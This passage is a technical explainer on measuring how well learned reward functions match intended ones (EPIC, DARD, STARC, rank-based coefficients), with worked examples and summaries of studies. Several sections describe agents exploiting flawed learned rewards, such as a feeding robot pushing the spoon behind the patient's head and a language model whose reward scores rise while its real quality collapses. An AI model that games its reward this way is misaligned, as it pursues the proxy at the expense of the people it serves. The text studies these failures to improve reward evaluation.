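For example, the shaped rewards average 5 for leaving X, −5 for leaving Y and 0 overall. The adjusted reward for moving from X to Y is 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. The original rewards average 0.5 in each room, so the adjusted reward for the same move is also 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.5.

EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation between the adjusted rewards over a sample of moves. This correlation is 1 if one list of numbers is an exact straight-line function of the other with a positive slope, and −1 if the slope is negative. Adding a constant to a list or multiplying it by a positive number changes nothing. The last step gives what Gleave and colleagues call the Pearson distance:

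distance = √((1 − correlation) / 2)

The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1. In the two-room example, the distance between the original and shaped rewards is 0 after adjustment and would be 0.38 without it. Path and Cliff have an EPIC distance of 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85.

Episode return correlation, which Gleave and colleagues use as a baseline, applies the same distance formula to whole episodes. It adds up each episode's rewards under each function and correlates the two lists of returns. In the undiscounted corridor, shaping adds 3 to the return of all three routes, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0.

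This works because all three routes start in the same cell. If the episodes start one, two and three steps from the goal and go straight there, their original returns are −1, −2 and −3. The doubled potential from earlier changes these to 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is then −1 and the distance is 1, the maximum, although the two rewards have the same optimal policies. Gleave and colleagues found a milder case in a task where an agent moves along a line from random starting points. The distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56 using episode return correlation and less than 0.001 using EPIC.

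### When the wrong sign is invisible

Suppose the oracle rewards in three cells are −3, −2 and −1, and the learned rewards are 12, 13 and 14. Each learned reward is 15 too high, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. Both rewards are 0 in the goal cell, so the oracle reward rises from −1 there while the learned reward drops from 14. Including the goal cell changes the correlation to about −0.69 and the distance to about 0.92.

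EPIC gives the same two distances if the reward depends only on the cell the agent is in and the sampled moves end in each cell equally often. Whether EPIC detects the wrong sign therefore depends on whether the researcher includes the terminal state. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) treats shifts as changes that preserve optimal policies, as Gleave and colleagues do. This is correct for the tasks they consider, which never end, but not for a task that ends at the goal.

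Including the terminal state isn't always enough, because it may be a small part of the sample. With these four cells, the correlation becomes positive if fewer than one in 39 sampled moves end in the goal. In an eight-by-eight grid with equal weights, one in 64 moves ends there. Adding 15 to the oracle reward everywhere except the goal makes the reward positive in every other cell, so the agent does best by never finishing. The correlation is still 0.84, and the distance is 0.29, about the same as between Path and Cliff.

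Episode return correlation detects the same error when episodes differ in length. If every step in the corridor earns +1 instead of −1, the three routes return 3, 5 and 7 instead of −3, −5 and −7, so the distance is 1. If all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the distance.

This affects how to read the distances of 0.54 for PRIOR and 0.82 for PEBBLE in Verma and Metcalf's grid. They call their measure "Episode Return Correlation Distance", shorten it to EPC and cite Gleave and colleagues, so they could mean either episode return correlation or EPIC. They also say that the measure isn't sensitive to whether rewards are negative or positive. That would be true of episode return correlation only if the episodes have equal length, and of EPIC only if the terminal state is left out.

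Both of Gleave and colleagues' measures use the Pearson distance. If Verma and Metcalf used it too, we can recover the correlations from 1 − 2 × distance²:

PRIOR: 1 − 2 × 0.54² = 0.42

PEBBLE: 1 − 2 × 0.82² = −0.34

On this reading, PEBBLE's constrained reward was further from the oracle than an unrelated reward, which would have a distance of about 0.71. If the reported distances are instead one minus the correlation, the correlations would be 0.46 for PRIOR and 0.18 for PEBBLE, and PEBBLE's reward would be weakly positively correlated with the oracle instead of negatively correlated. PRIOR's reward is closer to the oracle on either reading.

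### What a small EPIC distance promises

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on rewards learned for a maze in which an agent goes round a wall to a goal. A reward learned from preferences had a distance of 0.07 from the true reward, measured on moves from a randomly acting agent. Agents trained on it had an average return of −5.6, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. A reward learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, had a distance of 0.78 and led to a return of −30.7. The researchers then moved the wall and trained new agents on the same rewards. The preference reward again led to good behaviour and the other to bad behaviour, so distances measured in the first maze predicted success in the second. The test included only four learned rewards, two good and two poor, so it provides little evidence about whether EPIC can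 distinguish rewards that are closer in quality.

They also designed a reward called Mirage to make the measures fail. It matches the true reward except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the poor reward above. Its EPIC distance was only 0.02 on moves from the random agent and almost 0 on moves from an expert, because neither often visits the spot. On a mixture of the two agents' moves, the distance rose to 0.40. A researcher who didn't know where the false reward was might not have thought to try the mixture.

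Gleave and colleagues also proved that the EPIC distance limits how much return an agent can lose by following the optimal policy for the wrong reward. The loss is at most

16 × K × (typical size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K is larger if the sample gives little weight to moves that the optimal policies make. In a grid of 64 cells with four actions each, weighting all 256 moves equally guarantees only that K is at most 256. With K = 256, γ = 0.99 and rewards of size 1, the theorem's limit on the loss is about 410,000 times the distance. No policy can lose more than 200 here, so the limit is useful only for distances below about 0.0005. The theorem shows that the loss approaches 0 as the distance does, but it doesn't show that the loss is small at the preference reward's distance of 0.07.

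### Leaving out impossible moves

When EPIC averages over next states, it includes moves that can't happen. The eight-by-eight grid has 4,096 pairs of a current and a next cell, but only about 250 are possible moves. Gleave and colleagues deliberately included the impossible moves because they might be possible in another environment. But a network trained on real moves gets no data about jumps across the grid, so its output for them can be almost anything.

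Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw the next states from a model of how the environment behaves. Their measure, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), otherwise works like EPIC. The change matters for networks that take the next state as an input. A network that takes only the current state and action, like Verma and Metcalf's, gives a jump across the grid the same reward as an ordinary step.

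To test DARD, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that was correct on possible moves and random on impossible ones. Agents trained on it did well in a task where an agent avoids bouncing balls. Its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD but 0.64 under EPIC. In a task with a simulated robot arm, a reward learned from preferences led to an average return of 33, while one fitted directly to reward values led to 82. EPIC still placed the reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward, at 0.165 against 0.182. DARD correctly placed it farther away, at 0.064 against 0.050.

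The gap between those DARD distances is small for such a large difference in return. In the bouncing-ball task, the reward learned from preferences had a larger DARD distance, 0.11, yet its agents did better than agents trained on the true reward. So a single DARD threshold can't be used to judge learned rewards across tasks. Wulfe and colleagues also warn against using DARD where nearby moves all earn nearly the same reward, because the distance can then mostly reflect noise in the learned reward. Their example is a robot with short time steps whose reward is minus its distance to the goal.

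DARD has no proven limit on lost return, and Skalse and colleagues found that it doesn't fully exclude impossible moves. Its last term combines states from two different stages of a move, so it can still depend on the reward for an impossible move. In their example, three states form a fixed loop, and two reward functions are both 0 on every possible move. All policies do equally well under either function, but the DARD distance between the two functions is positive because they differ on impossible moves.

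### What STARC guarantees

Skalse and colleagues' STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) measures treat two rewards as the same exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. EPIC can't do this because it doesn't remove shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes, such as the two icy cells described earlier.

One version of STARC starts with any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and replaces the reward for each action with that action's advantage. The advantage is the expected return from taking the action once and then following the policy, minus the expected return from following the policy throughout. This removes potential shaping and shifts of reward between outcomes. STARC then scales the advantages from each reward function to the same overall size and measures the ordinary distance between the two sets. If size means the square root of the sum of squares,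 the distance runs from 0 to 2.

To compute a STARC distance, the researcher has to specify how the environment works, including where episodes end. With that information, rewards of −1 and +1 per step in the corridor produce exactly opposite advantages, so the distance between the two reward functions is 2.

Skalse and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the loss from using one reward function in place of another. The loss is the drop in true return from switching to a policy that the wrong reward rates at least as highly as the old one, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. It is at most a constant times the STARC distance between the two rewards, and for some pair of policies it is at least another constant times that distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. The constants depend on the environment, and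 the theorems don't guarantee that they are close together.

In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments of 32 states, Skalse and colleagues correlated each measure with the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. The results also depended heavily on how size was measured, and with one poor choice EPIC's correlation fell to 0.052.

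These results come from environments small enough to calculate the distances exactly. In a simulated robot-arm task, the researchers had to estimate them from samples, and the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.90, although the actual distance is 0. They suggest the estimate was too high because it adds up absolute values, so random errors can't cancel. The estimated distance between the true reward and its exact opposite was 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly, but nobody could have told from the 0.90 alone that the shaped reward was equivalent to the true one.

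### Measures that compare rankings

All the measures so far need the oracle reward, which researchers don't have when the judge is a person. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced in March 2025, needs only the judge's preferences. It is the rank correlation mentioned at the start, Kendall's tau-b:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the judge rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the judge. In the corridor, a reward of −1 per step ranks all three pairs of routes the same way as a judge who prefers shorter routes, so its score is 1. A reward of +1 per step ranks all three pairs the opposite way from that judge, so its score is −1.

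The size of the gaps between returns affects the coefficient only if it changes a ranking. In the earlier gamble, a reward function that gives 11 for a win and one that gives 9 both score 1 if the judge compares single outcomes. The coefficient also allows comparisons between distributions of trajectories, such as the gamble against the safe 0, which would distinguish the two reward functions.

Two small studies suggest that the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient helps people who design rewards. In the first, 11 practitioners chose between two finished reward functions, and having the coefficient raised their success rate by 41 per cent. In the follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners set eight weights in the reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them saw the coefficient, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of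 the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use the coefficient as their main measure because training policies in their simulators would take too much computation. They rank 500 trajectories with the same start by the learned reward and by the true reward. In an insulin-dosing task, their method scored 0.85 when a language model judged the comparisons from a written description. A reward that a language model wrote from the same description scored 0.27. If there were no ties, the two rewards ordered about 92 and 64 per cent of pairs correctly.

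The 500 trajectories came from agents that were being trained on the true reward, so they show how the learned reward ranks attempts at the intended task. They may not include the behaviour of an agent that exploits the learned reward's mistakes. In a separate experiment with a scripted judge, the researchers also fitted the judge to these trajectories, which probably made the scores in that experiment somewhat too high.

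The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient compares rankings of whole policies instead of trajectories. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Ou and colleagues start with trajectories from a good policy and a worse one. They train a policy to copy the worse trajectories, then change it in steps towards the good policy, using an estimate of how valuable each action is to an expert. In theory, every step improves the policy, so the correct order is known. They run the policies in the environment, rank them by their returns under the reward being tested, and compare this ranking with the correct order using Spearman's rank correlation. If the reward swaps the best two of five policies, the score is 0.9.

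They tested the measure in 10 versions of a gridworld where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The true reward is higher for a faster finish. Two of the faulty rewards add a bonus for visiting a distracting cell:

| Reward | STARC distance | Trajectory coefficient | Policy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
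| Small bonus for the wrong cell | 1.66 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Large bonus for the wrong cell | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Constant reward | 1.60 | −1.00 | −0.94 |

The first four rewards all had the maximum trajectory coefficient because the data were so easy to separate. For each version of the task, the researchers used five trajectories from a trained agent and five from a half-trained one, and even a reward with a large bonus for the wrong cell separated the two groups. Comparing trajectories from agents at several skill levels might have revealed the difference. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that the STARC distance for the shaped reward should be 0, so the 1.32 must come from how Wang and colleagues calculated it.

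A positive constant would explain the constant reward's low scores, because a faster agent collects it fewer times, which reverses the ranking. Wang and colleagues also state that adding a constant to a reward never changes the policy coefficient. That holds if all episodes are equally long or never end, but in this gridworld, adding a large enough positive constant would reverse the true reward's ranking too.

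The policy coefficient also depends on an accurate estimate of the expert's action values, which Wang and colleagues say is hard to get from a few comparisons. They add that a high score is evidence for a reward only within the behaviour the data covers.

### Similar weights, different routes

Robotics researchers often write a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the length of a path and how jerky it is. They compare the learned weights with the true ones, or compare the returns of the resulting paths. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, show that both methods can be misleading.

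In their first example, a simulated vehicle plans a smooth path to a destination. A user gives equal weight to length and jerkiness, (0.5, 0.5). One learner estimates (0.4, 0.6) and another (0.6, 0.4). The usual measure of similarity, called alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights. It is 0.98 for both learners, but their paths are not equally good:

| Weights used | Return, first destination | Return, second destination |
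|---|---|---|
| True weights | −5.84 | −3.39 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | −6.36 | −3.39 |

The first learner does better on the way to the first destination, and the second learner does better on the way to the second. Alignment depends only on the weights, so it can't show this difference. Returns can show it, but only for the destination the researchers tested.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that the loss in return can be arbitrarily large even if alignment is very close to 1, and that a nearly perfect score in one task guarantees nothing about the score in another. To see how often this matters, they compared random sets of weights in three robot planning tasks: moving among people, driving a car and serving drinks. The average correlation between alignment and return was only 0.41 to 0.45. Returns in different versions of the same task had a correlation of 0.44 for moving,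 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. Because the weights were not learned, they were probably more scattered than a reasonable learner's estimates, and the correlations among good estimates could be higher or lower.

In Roadworld, by contrast, the driver's true and estimated weights had a lower alignment than in the vehicle example, about 0.93, but they led to the same choice of routes apart from ties.

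### Which errors each measure detects

The table assumes a task that can end early, since that is where the zero point matters.

| Measure | Wrong sign or zero point | Wrong relative sizes | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Detected if enough sampled moves reach the terminal state | Detected on the sampled moves | Impossible moves; harmless shifts between outcomes |
| DARD | As for EPIC | As for EPIC | A poor model of the environment; noise where nearby rewards are similar |
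| STARC, calculated exactly | Detected if it changes the ranking of policies | Detected if they change the ranking of policies | A wrong description of the environment |
| Episode return correlation | Detected if episodes differ in length | Detected if they change how returns compare | Shaping, if episodes start in different places |
| Trajectory coefficient | Detected if it reverses a compared pair | Missed unless they change an order | Pairs that are too easy; shaping, if starts differ |
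| Policy coefficient | Detected if it changes the order of the policies tested | Missed unless they change that order | Poor estimates of the expert's values |
| Alignment of weights | Missed, unless the constant has its own weight | Detected, but not their effect on behaviour | Small errors in weight that change the route |

Reward in the wrong place is harder to detect with measures based on whole episodes. The faulty rewards in the FoodLava maze and the tomato grid would still have ranked many ordinary episodes correctly. EPIC or DARD could detect the FoodLava error from a modest number of moves just below the food. Measuring the tomato robot's mistake requires data in which the robot stays at or returns to a tomato it has already watered.

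## Why is a successful policy weak evidence that the reward is right?

All of these measures take more work than checking whether an agent trained on the learned reward succeeds. But success is strong evidence that the reward is right only if a wrong reward would probably have led to failure. In the eight-by-eight grid, a network restricted to negative outputs would have produced the best route without any preference data, so the agent's success there was very weak evidence that the learned reward was right. Many other wrong rewards would also have led to success.

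### One route, many rewards

Take the three-step corridor again, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent can step forward or back, and a step back from the first cell leaves it where it is. The intended reward is −1 per step. The last column gives a very different reward function:

| Move | Intended reward | Strange reward |
|---|---|---|
| First cell, forward | −1 | 6.8 |
| First cell, back | −1 | 0.4 |
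| Second cell, forward | −1 | −38 |
| Second cell, back | −1 | −7 |
| Third cell, forward (into the goal) | −1 | 40 |
| Third cell, back | −1 | 41 |

The strange reward and the intended reward have the same single optimal policy, which is to walk straight to the goal. Yet under the strange reward, an agent in the second cell loses 38 by going forward and only 7 by going back. In the third cell, it gets a higher reward for turning around than for finishing.

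The recipe for such rewards comes from Skalse and colleagues. Choose any number Ψ(s) for each state before the goal, and 0 for the goal. Then set the rewards so that every action satisfies

expected reward + γ × (expected Ψ of the next state) ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that are best under the intended reward, and for no others. Each Ψ(s) is then the value of its state under the new reward, because the best actions reach it and all the others fall short.

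The strange reward uses values of 5, −2 and 40 for the three cells. In the second cell, going forward gives −38 + 0.9 × 40 = −2, which matches the value chosen for that cell. Going back gives −7 + 0.9 × 5 = −2.5, which is 0.5 lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same set of optimal policies if and only if such numbers exist. Potential shaping meets this condition and keeps the shortfall of each wrong action the same, but the condition allows the shortfalls to be any positive numbers.

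In the five-by-five grid, each of the 24 cells before the goal has four moves, so a reward function contains 96 numbers. Right and down are equally good in 16 of the cells, and only one of them is best in each of the other eight, which makes 40 best moves and 56 worse ones. Someone who wants a different reward with the same best moves can freely choose 80 numbers: 24 values, one for each cell, and 56 positive shortfalls, one for each worse move. The other 16 are then fixed, because right and down must stay equally good in 16 cells.

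Even this count assumes that the tester knows every best move in every cell. A single successful run shows only one good action in each cell it visits. If the other actions might be equally good, a reward of 0 everywhere also fits the run, because it makes every policy optimal. An agent trained on that reward would succeed only by luck, but its success wouldn't rule the reward out.

### Cells off the route

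An agent that goes right until the wall and then down visits nine of the grid's 25 cells. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal policy's paths place almost no limits on the rewards in states it never visits, except that those rewards must not make leaving the path better than staying on it.

For example, suppose the learned reward matches the intended one along the route, gives −33 for any step off it, and gives +1 for every step taken from the other 16 cells. Wandering among those cells forever is worth 10. Stepping off the route at the start is worth −33 + 0.9 × 10 = −24, slightly less than the −23 for following the route, so the agent stays on the route. A thousand successful runs from the start corner would look the same as runs under the intended reward. But an agent placed in any of the other 16 cells would never reach the goal.

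More tests from the same start don't help here, but tests from other starting cells do, if the designer thinks to run them and can put the robot there.

### When the environment changes

A learned reward can give every policy the correct expected return in one environment but not in a slightly different one. For example, the icy step from earlier is equally likely to end in the cell ahead or the cell to the side. Suppose the intended reward is −1 either way. A learned reward of +9 for landing ahead and −11 for landing to the side also averages −1, so it gives every policy the same expected return as the intended reward.

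Someone then spreads grit on the ice, and the step ends in the cell ahead nine times out of ten. The intended reward is still −1, but the learned reward now averages

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−11) = 7

The average could have been any other number. If the learned reward is x for landing ahead and y for landing to the side, the two conditions are

Before the grit: 0.5x + 0.5y = −1

After the grit: 0.9x + 0.1y = any chosen number

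These equations always have a solution. For an average of −101, for instance, x is −126 and y is 124.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's outcome probabilities differ between two environments, a reward function equivalent to the intended one in the first environment can give that action any average reward in the second. Their proof solves the same pair of equations for each affected action. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions both add up to 1 and so can't be multiples of each other. If the change affects every action, the learned reward may be equivalent to any reward function in the new environment.

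Testing policies on the original ice could not expose the problem, because it doesn't change any policy's expected return. Comparing individual segments can expose it, because the judge sees where the agent landed and the learned reward predicts that the judge will strongly prefer lucky steps to unlucky ones. With unlimited comparisons of the most informative kind described earlier, the learner would reject +9 and −11. Those comparisons would still provide no information about outcomes that were impossible on the original ice.

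The theorem also requires a reward function that depends on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, as in Verma and Metcalf's network, it can't be shifted between an action's possible outcomes. Skalse and colleagues note that the ambiguity then disappears. But the designer has to assume that the judge cares where an action leads only because of what happens afterwards.

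A reward that doesn't depend on the next state can still fail when the environment's dynamics change. The strange corridor reward, for example, depends only on the cell and the action. Suppose a door shuts behind the agent when it enters the third cell, so stepping back leaves the agent in place. The agent can now earn 41 at every step by pushing against the door, for a return of 410, while entering the goal is worth 40. Under the intended reward, the door doesn't change the best route.

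### Training a second agent

A learned reward can fail even when the environment stays the same, because most successful agents in this field did not learn from the finished reward. They trained while the reward was changing, and each new version only had to help them improve on what they could already do. In 2023, McKinney and colleagues tested what happens when an agent learns from the finished reward from scratch. They froze each learned reward, trained a new agent on it, and scored both the new agent and the original one with the oracle reward.

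Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running forward and loses some for effort. A scripted judge, whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry model, compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step segments over 50 rounds. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how long the first agent trained per round, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps, or one million to eight million in total. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each, for 50 retraining runs.

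As the first agent trained longer, it ran better, but the new agents did worse. Someone who chose a reward because its first agent ran well would therefore have tended to choose a bad one for training new agents.

The preference data may explain this. With eight million steps, the first agent became good so quickly that most of the segments showed it running well. With one million, the segments covered good, bad and middling behaviour more evenly. McKinney and colleagues think the reward learned from the first kind of data was accurate among good runs but gave poor guidance to an untrained agent, whose clumsy movements were rare in that data. They did not test this by changing the data directly, so it remains a hypothesis.

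The failure was clearer in a 20-by-20 grid, where a wall with a two-cell gap separates an inside room from an outside one and the agent should stay inside. The judge compared 2,500 pairs of 30-step segments, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. When a single network represented the reward, some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

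The original agents had spent most of their time inside, so the data contained little about the outside room. The network sometimes gave a cell there a higher reward than any cell inside. An agent that already stayed inside never found such a cell, but the new agents did because the researchers calculated their policies for the whole grid at once.

Averaging five networks removed the failures, with all the new agents doing at least as well as the original ones. The original agents' performance hardly changed. Each network trained on a different resampling of the comparisons, so they tended to make different mistakes about the outside room. If the mistakes were independent, averaging would shrink a typical one by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five), which can be enough to bring a false peak below the true rewards inside.

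Retraining does not always fail. In a simpler 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 10 in one corner, the new agents did slightly better than the original ones, and longer training between rounds did not hurt their performance. But the learned rewards got further from the oracle by EPIC distance after 400,000 training steps, so the new agents succeeded despite a decline in the reward, as the original agents could. All of these tasks have simple oracle rewards, and McKinney and colleagues warn that remedies that worked on them may not work at larger scale.

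### Good predictions, bad behaviour

A designer might instead check how well a reward predicts held-out comparisons, and expect one that predicts them well to produce a good policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on a patient's arm.

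They gave the learner every advantage they could. The inputs contained all the relevant information, and there were 52,326 comparisons from a scripted judge. (That is exactly the number of pairs that 324 recordings can form, so there was less variety than the figure suggests.) The test set contained 1,770 comparisons of other recordings. The researchers then trained one set of agents on the learned reward and another on the oracle reward:

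| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test comparisons predicted correctly | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success, trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success, trained on oracle reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Oracle return, trained on learned reward | −43 | −27 | −47 |
| Oracle return, trained on oracle reward | −6 | 129 | 248 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward rated the bad agents above the good ones, so the training algorithm did not cause the bad behavior. In Feeding, for example, the learned reward gave an average return of 277 to the agents trained on it and 124 to the agents that fed the patient properly.

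The Feeding reward used the spoon's position relative to the mouth as if it were distance from the mouth. On a scale where the mouth is at 0, a spoon 10 cm in front of it would be at +10 and a spoon 10 cm behind it would be at −10. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, where a lower number means a closer spoon. A reward that rises as the number falls ranks those recordings correctly, but an agent trained on it keeps moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

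In Reacher, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher oracle reward in the recordings, so the learned reward function included a small bonus for speed. The bonus hardly affected any prediction over the range of speeds in the recordings, but the trained arm folded up and spun so fast that the bonus outweighed the rest of the learned reward.

Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed helped a lot in Reacher. It didn't help in Feeding, where the reward needs the misleading input, the spoon's position. When the judge made errors, the policies got worse but test accuracy stayed high. In one comparison, rewards with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out data produced worse behaviour than rewards that were trained on less data and had 98.5 per cent accuracy.

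Withholding a relevant input from the reward network had an even larger effect. When the network's input did not include whether food was still on the spoon, agents trained on its reward succeeded 4 per cent of the time, because they brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. With that input included, agents succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Agents trained on the oracle reward could do the task without any input about the food.

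Measuring distance to the oracle reward didn't necessarily help either. On the recordings used for learning, rewards learned from a judge who made errors were closer to the oracle by EPIC distance than rewards learned from a perfect judge. On the states the trained agents visited, the rewards learned from the judge who made errors were further away.

A low average error can hide a mistake that is rare in the data but common once the agent finds it. Suppose one recorded step in a thousand ends in a cell where the learned reward is 10 too high, and the reward is exact everywhere else. The average error is only 0.01, but an agent that moves to that cell and stays there gets a reward that is 10 too high at every step. If only one recorded step in a million ended there, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the agent would behave just as badly.

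Fluri and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a sufficiently low average error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy, but how low it has to be depends on the data. For any fixed error above zero, there are plausible data distributions under which a reward with that error leads to a bad policy.

Tien and colleagues' main experiments used recordings fixed in advance, so the judge never saw a spinning arm or a spoon behind the head. New comparisons during training might have corrected the mistakes, as they did for the boundary of the food region in the FoodLava maze. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against trusting accuracy on a fixed test set, but weaker evidence about methods that keep asking the judge for comparisons.

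### Does accuracy predict how well a language model turns out?

Developers of language models often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of ranked answers. Whether this works depends on how they use the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, so the language model doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, the language model trains on the reward model's scores and can drift towards answers unlike those in the benchmark.

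*RewardBench 2* (2025) measures the accuracy of reward models on 1,865 prompts. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with results on standard tests. Accuracy was less informative for the 17 reward models used in reinforcement learning with PPO, a common training algorithm. Low accuracy was somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models with accuracy scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all trained about equally good language models.

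The exceptions were reward models built from a different family of language model than the one being trained, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of these had top benchmark scores but often failed to improve the language model. The researchers recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

Razin and colleagues supported their proof about nearly equal scores with an experiment. They built a perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps between its scores and compared it with five ordinary ones, which ranked between 59 and 66 per cent of the language model's own answers correctly. The language model improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate one. After one pass through the training prompts, true improvement had a correlation of −0.28 with accuracy on those answers, 0.83 with the spread of the scores, and 0.94 with accuracy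 and spread combined.

The negative correlation should not be taken as typical, because the researchers tested only a few reward models and designed one of them to be accurate and slow. They also say that accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit in longer training. In a separate test of publicly available reward models, the best one differed from one language model to another, so a single ranking can't identify the best reward model for every language model.

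Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some mistakes do no harm and others even help. Suppose a language model gives the best answer, worth 1, one time in a thousand and a mediocre answer, worth 0.8, one time in ten. All its other answers are worth −1, so the average is about −0.82. In the simplified model that the researchers analyse, training pushes each answer up by its probability times its advantage over the average:

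Mediocre answer: 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.82) = 0.162

Best answer: 0.001 × (1 + 0.82) = 0.0018

Training pushes the language model toward the mediocre answer about 90 times as strongly as toward the best one. The language model soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and then takes very long to switch to the best answer. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, it is less accurate on a test, but the language model learns to give the best answer directly.

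Shang and colleagues then trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes unlikely to matter in training. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. The main experiments used another reward model in place of the true reward, though the researchers saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the results.

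A reward model can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write an explanation before choosing. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The reward model correctly picks the kinder reply, but its explanation gives the reply's bullet points as the reason. Training on its choices could teach a language model to use more bullet points instead of being kind.

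They compared two such reward models whose accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. A language model trained with the first kept improving. A language model trained with the second also got steadily higher scores from its reward model, but its performance on independent tests collapsed. On the three benchmarks, the second reward model gave unsound reasons for 37 to 62 per cent of its correct choices, compared with 20 to 40 per cent for the first.

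Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained language model. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a choice counted only if the reason for it was also sound. But these figures come from a small group of reward models, including the one that caused the collapse and several that the team had trained to give better reasons. Most of the models' accuracies were also very close together, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote or compiled the reference reasons and judged the reward models' reasons against them.

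Best-of-N results are sometimes less reassuring than in *RewardBench 2*. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' tastes, finds rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Two older benchmarks of personal preferences did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. These figures appear to come from rankings of only six reward models, which would make them very uncertain. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), retraining a reward model on a captioning model's own checked outputs made the reward model better at picking captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy. The paper recommends testing a reward model on samples from the policy it will be used with.

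Whether a policy looks successful can depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares a judge model before and after it was trained to evaluate answers. When the judge reasoned before answering, the language model trained with the improved judge reached an Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the one trained with the original judge was at 542 at that same point. A developer who tested the first model at its peak would have seen a success and had no warning of the fall. When the judge answered directly, the language model trained with the improved judge was better throughout, with a peak of 961 against 476.

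### When only the policy matters

None of this is a reason to reject a policy that works. If a company trains a robot in one warehouse, tests it thoroughly there and never uses the reward again, the numbers inside the reward function don't matter. Verma and Metcalf base their standard for a "well-aligned" reward on this view.

Theory partly supports judging a reward by the policy it produces. Skalse and colleagues find that, with unlimited data, most kinds of data they study are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment. The main exception is error-free comparisons, as in the earlier gamble example. Requiring the exact oracle reward would therefore rule out many rewards that produce an optimal policy.

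Judging a reward only by its optimal policy is still risky, because training often stops short of the optimum. Under the strange corridor reward, an agent in the third cell can step back and forward for ever:

Going back and forth: (41 − 0.9 × 38) / (1 − 0.81) = 35.8

Entering the goal: 40

An agent that goes back and forth without ever reaching the goal gets 89 per cent of the best possible return under the learned reward. Under the intended reward, its return is −10, the worst possible. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just the best ones.

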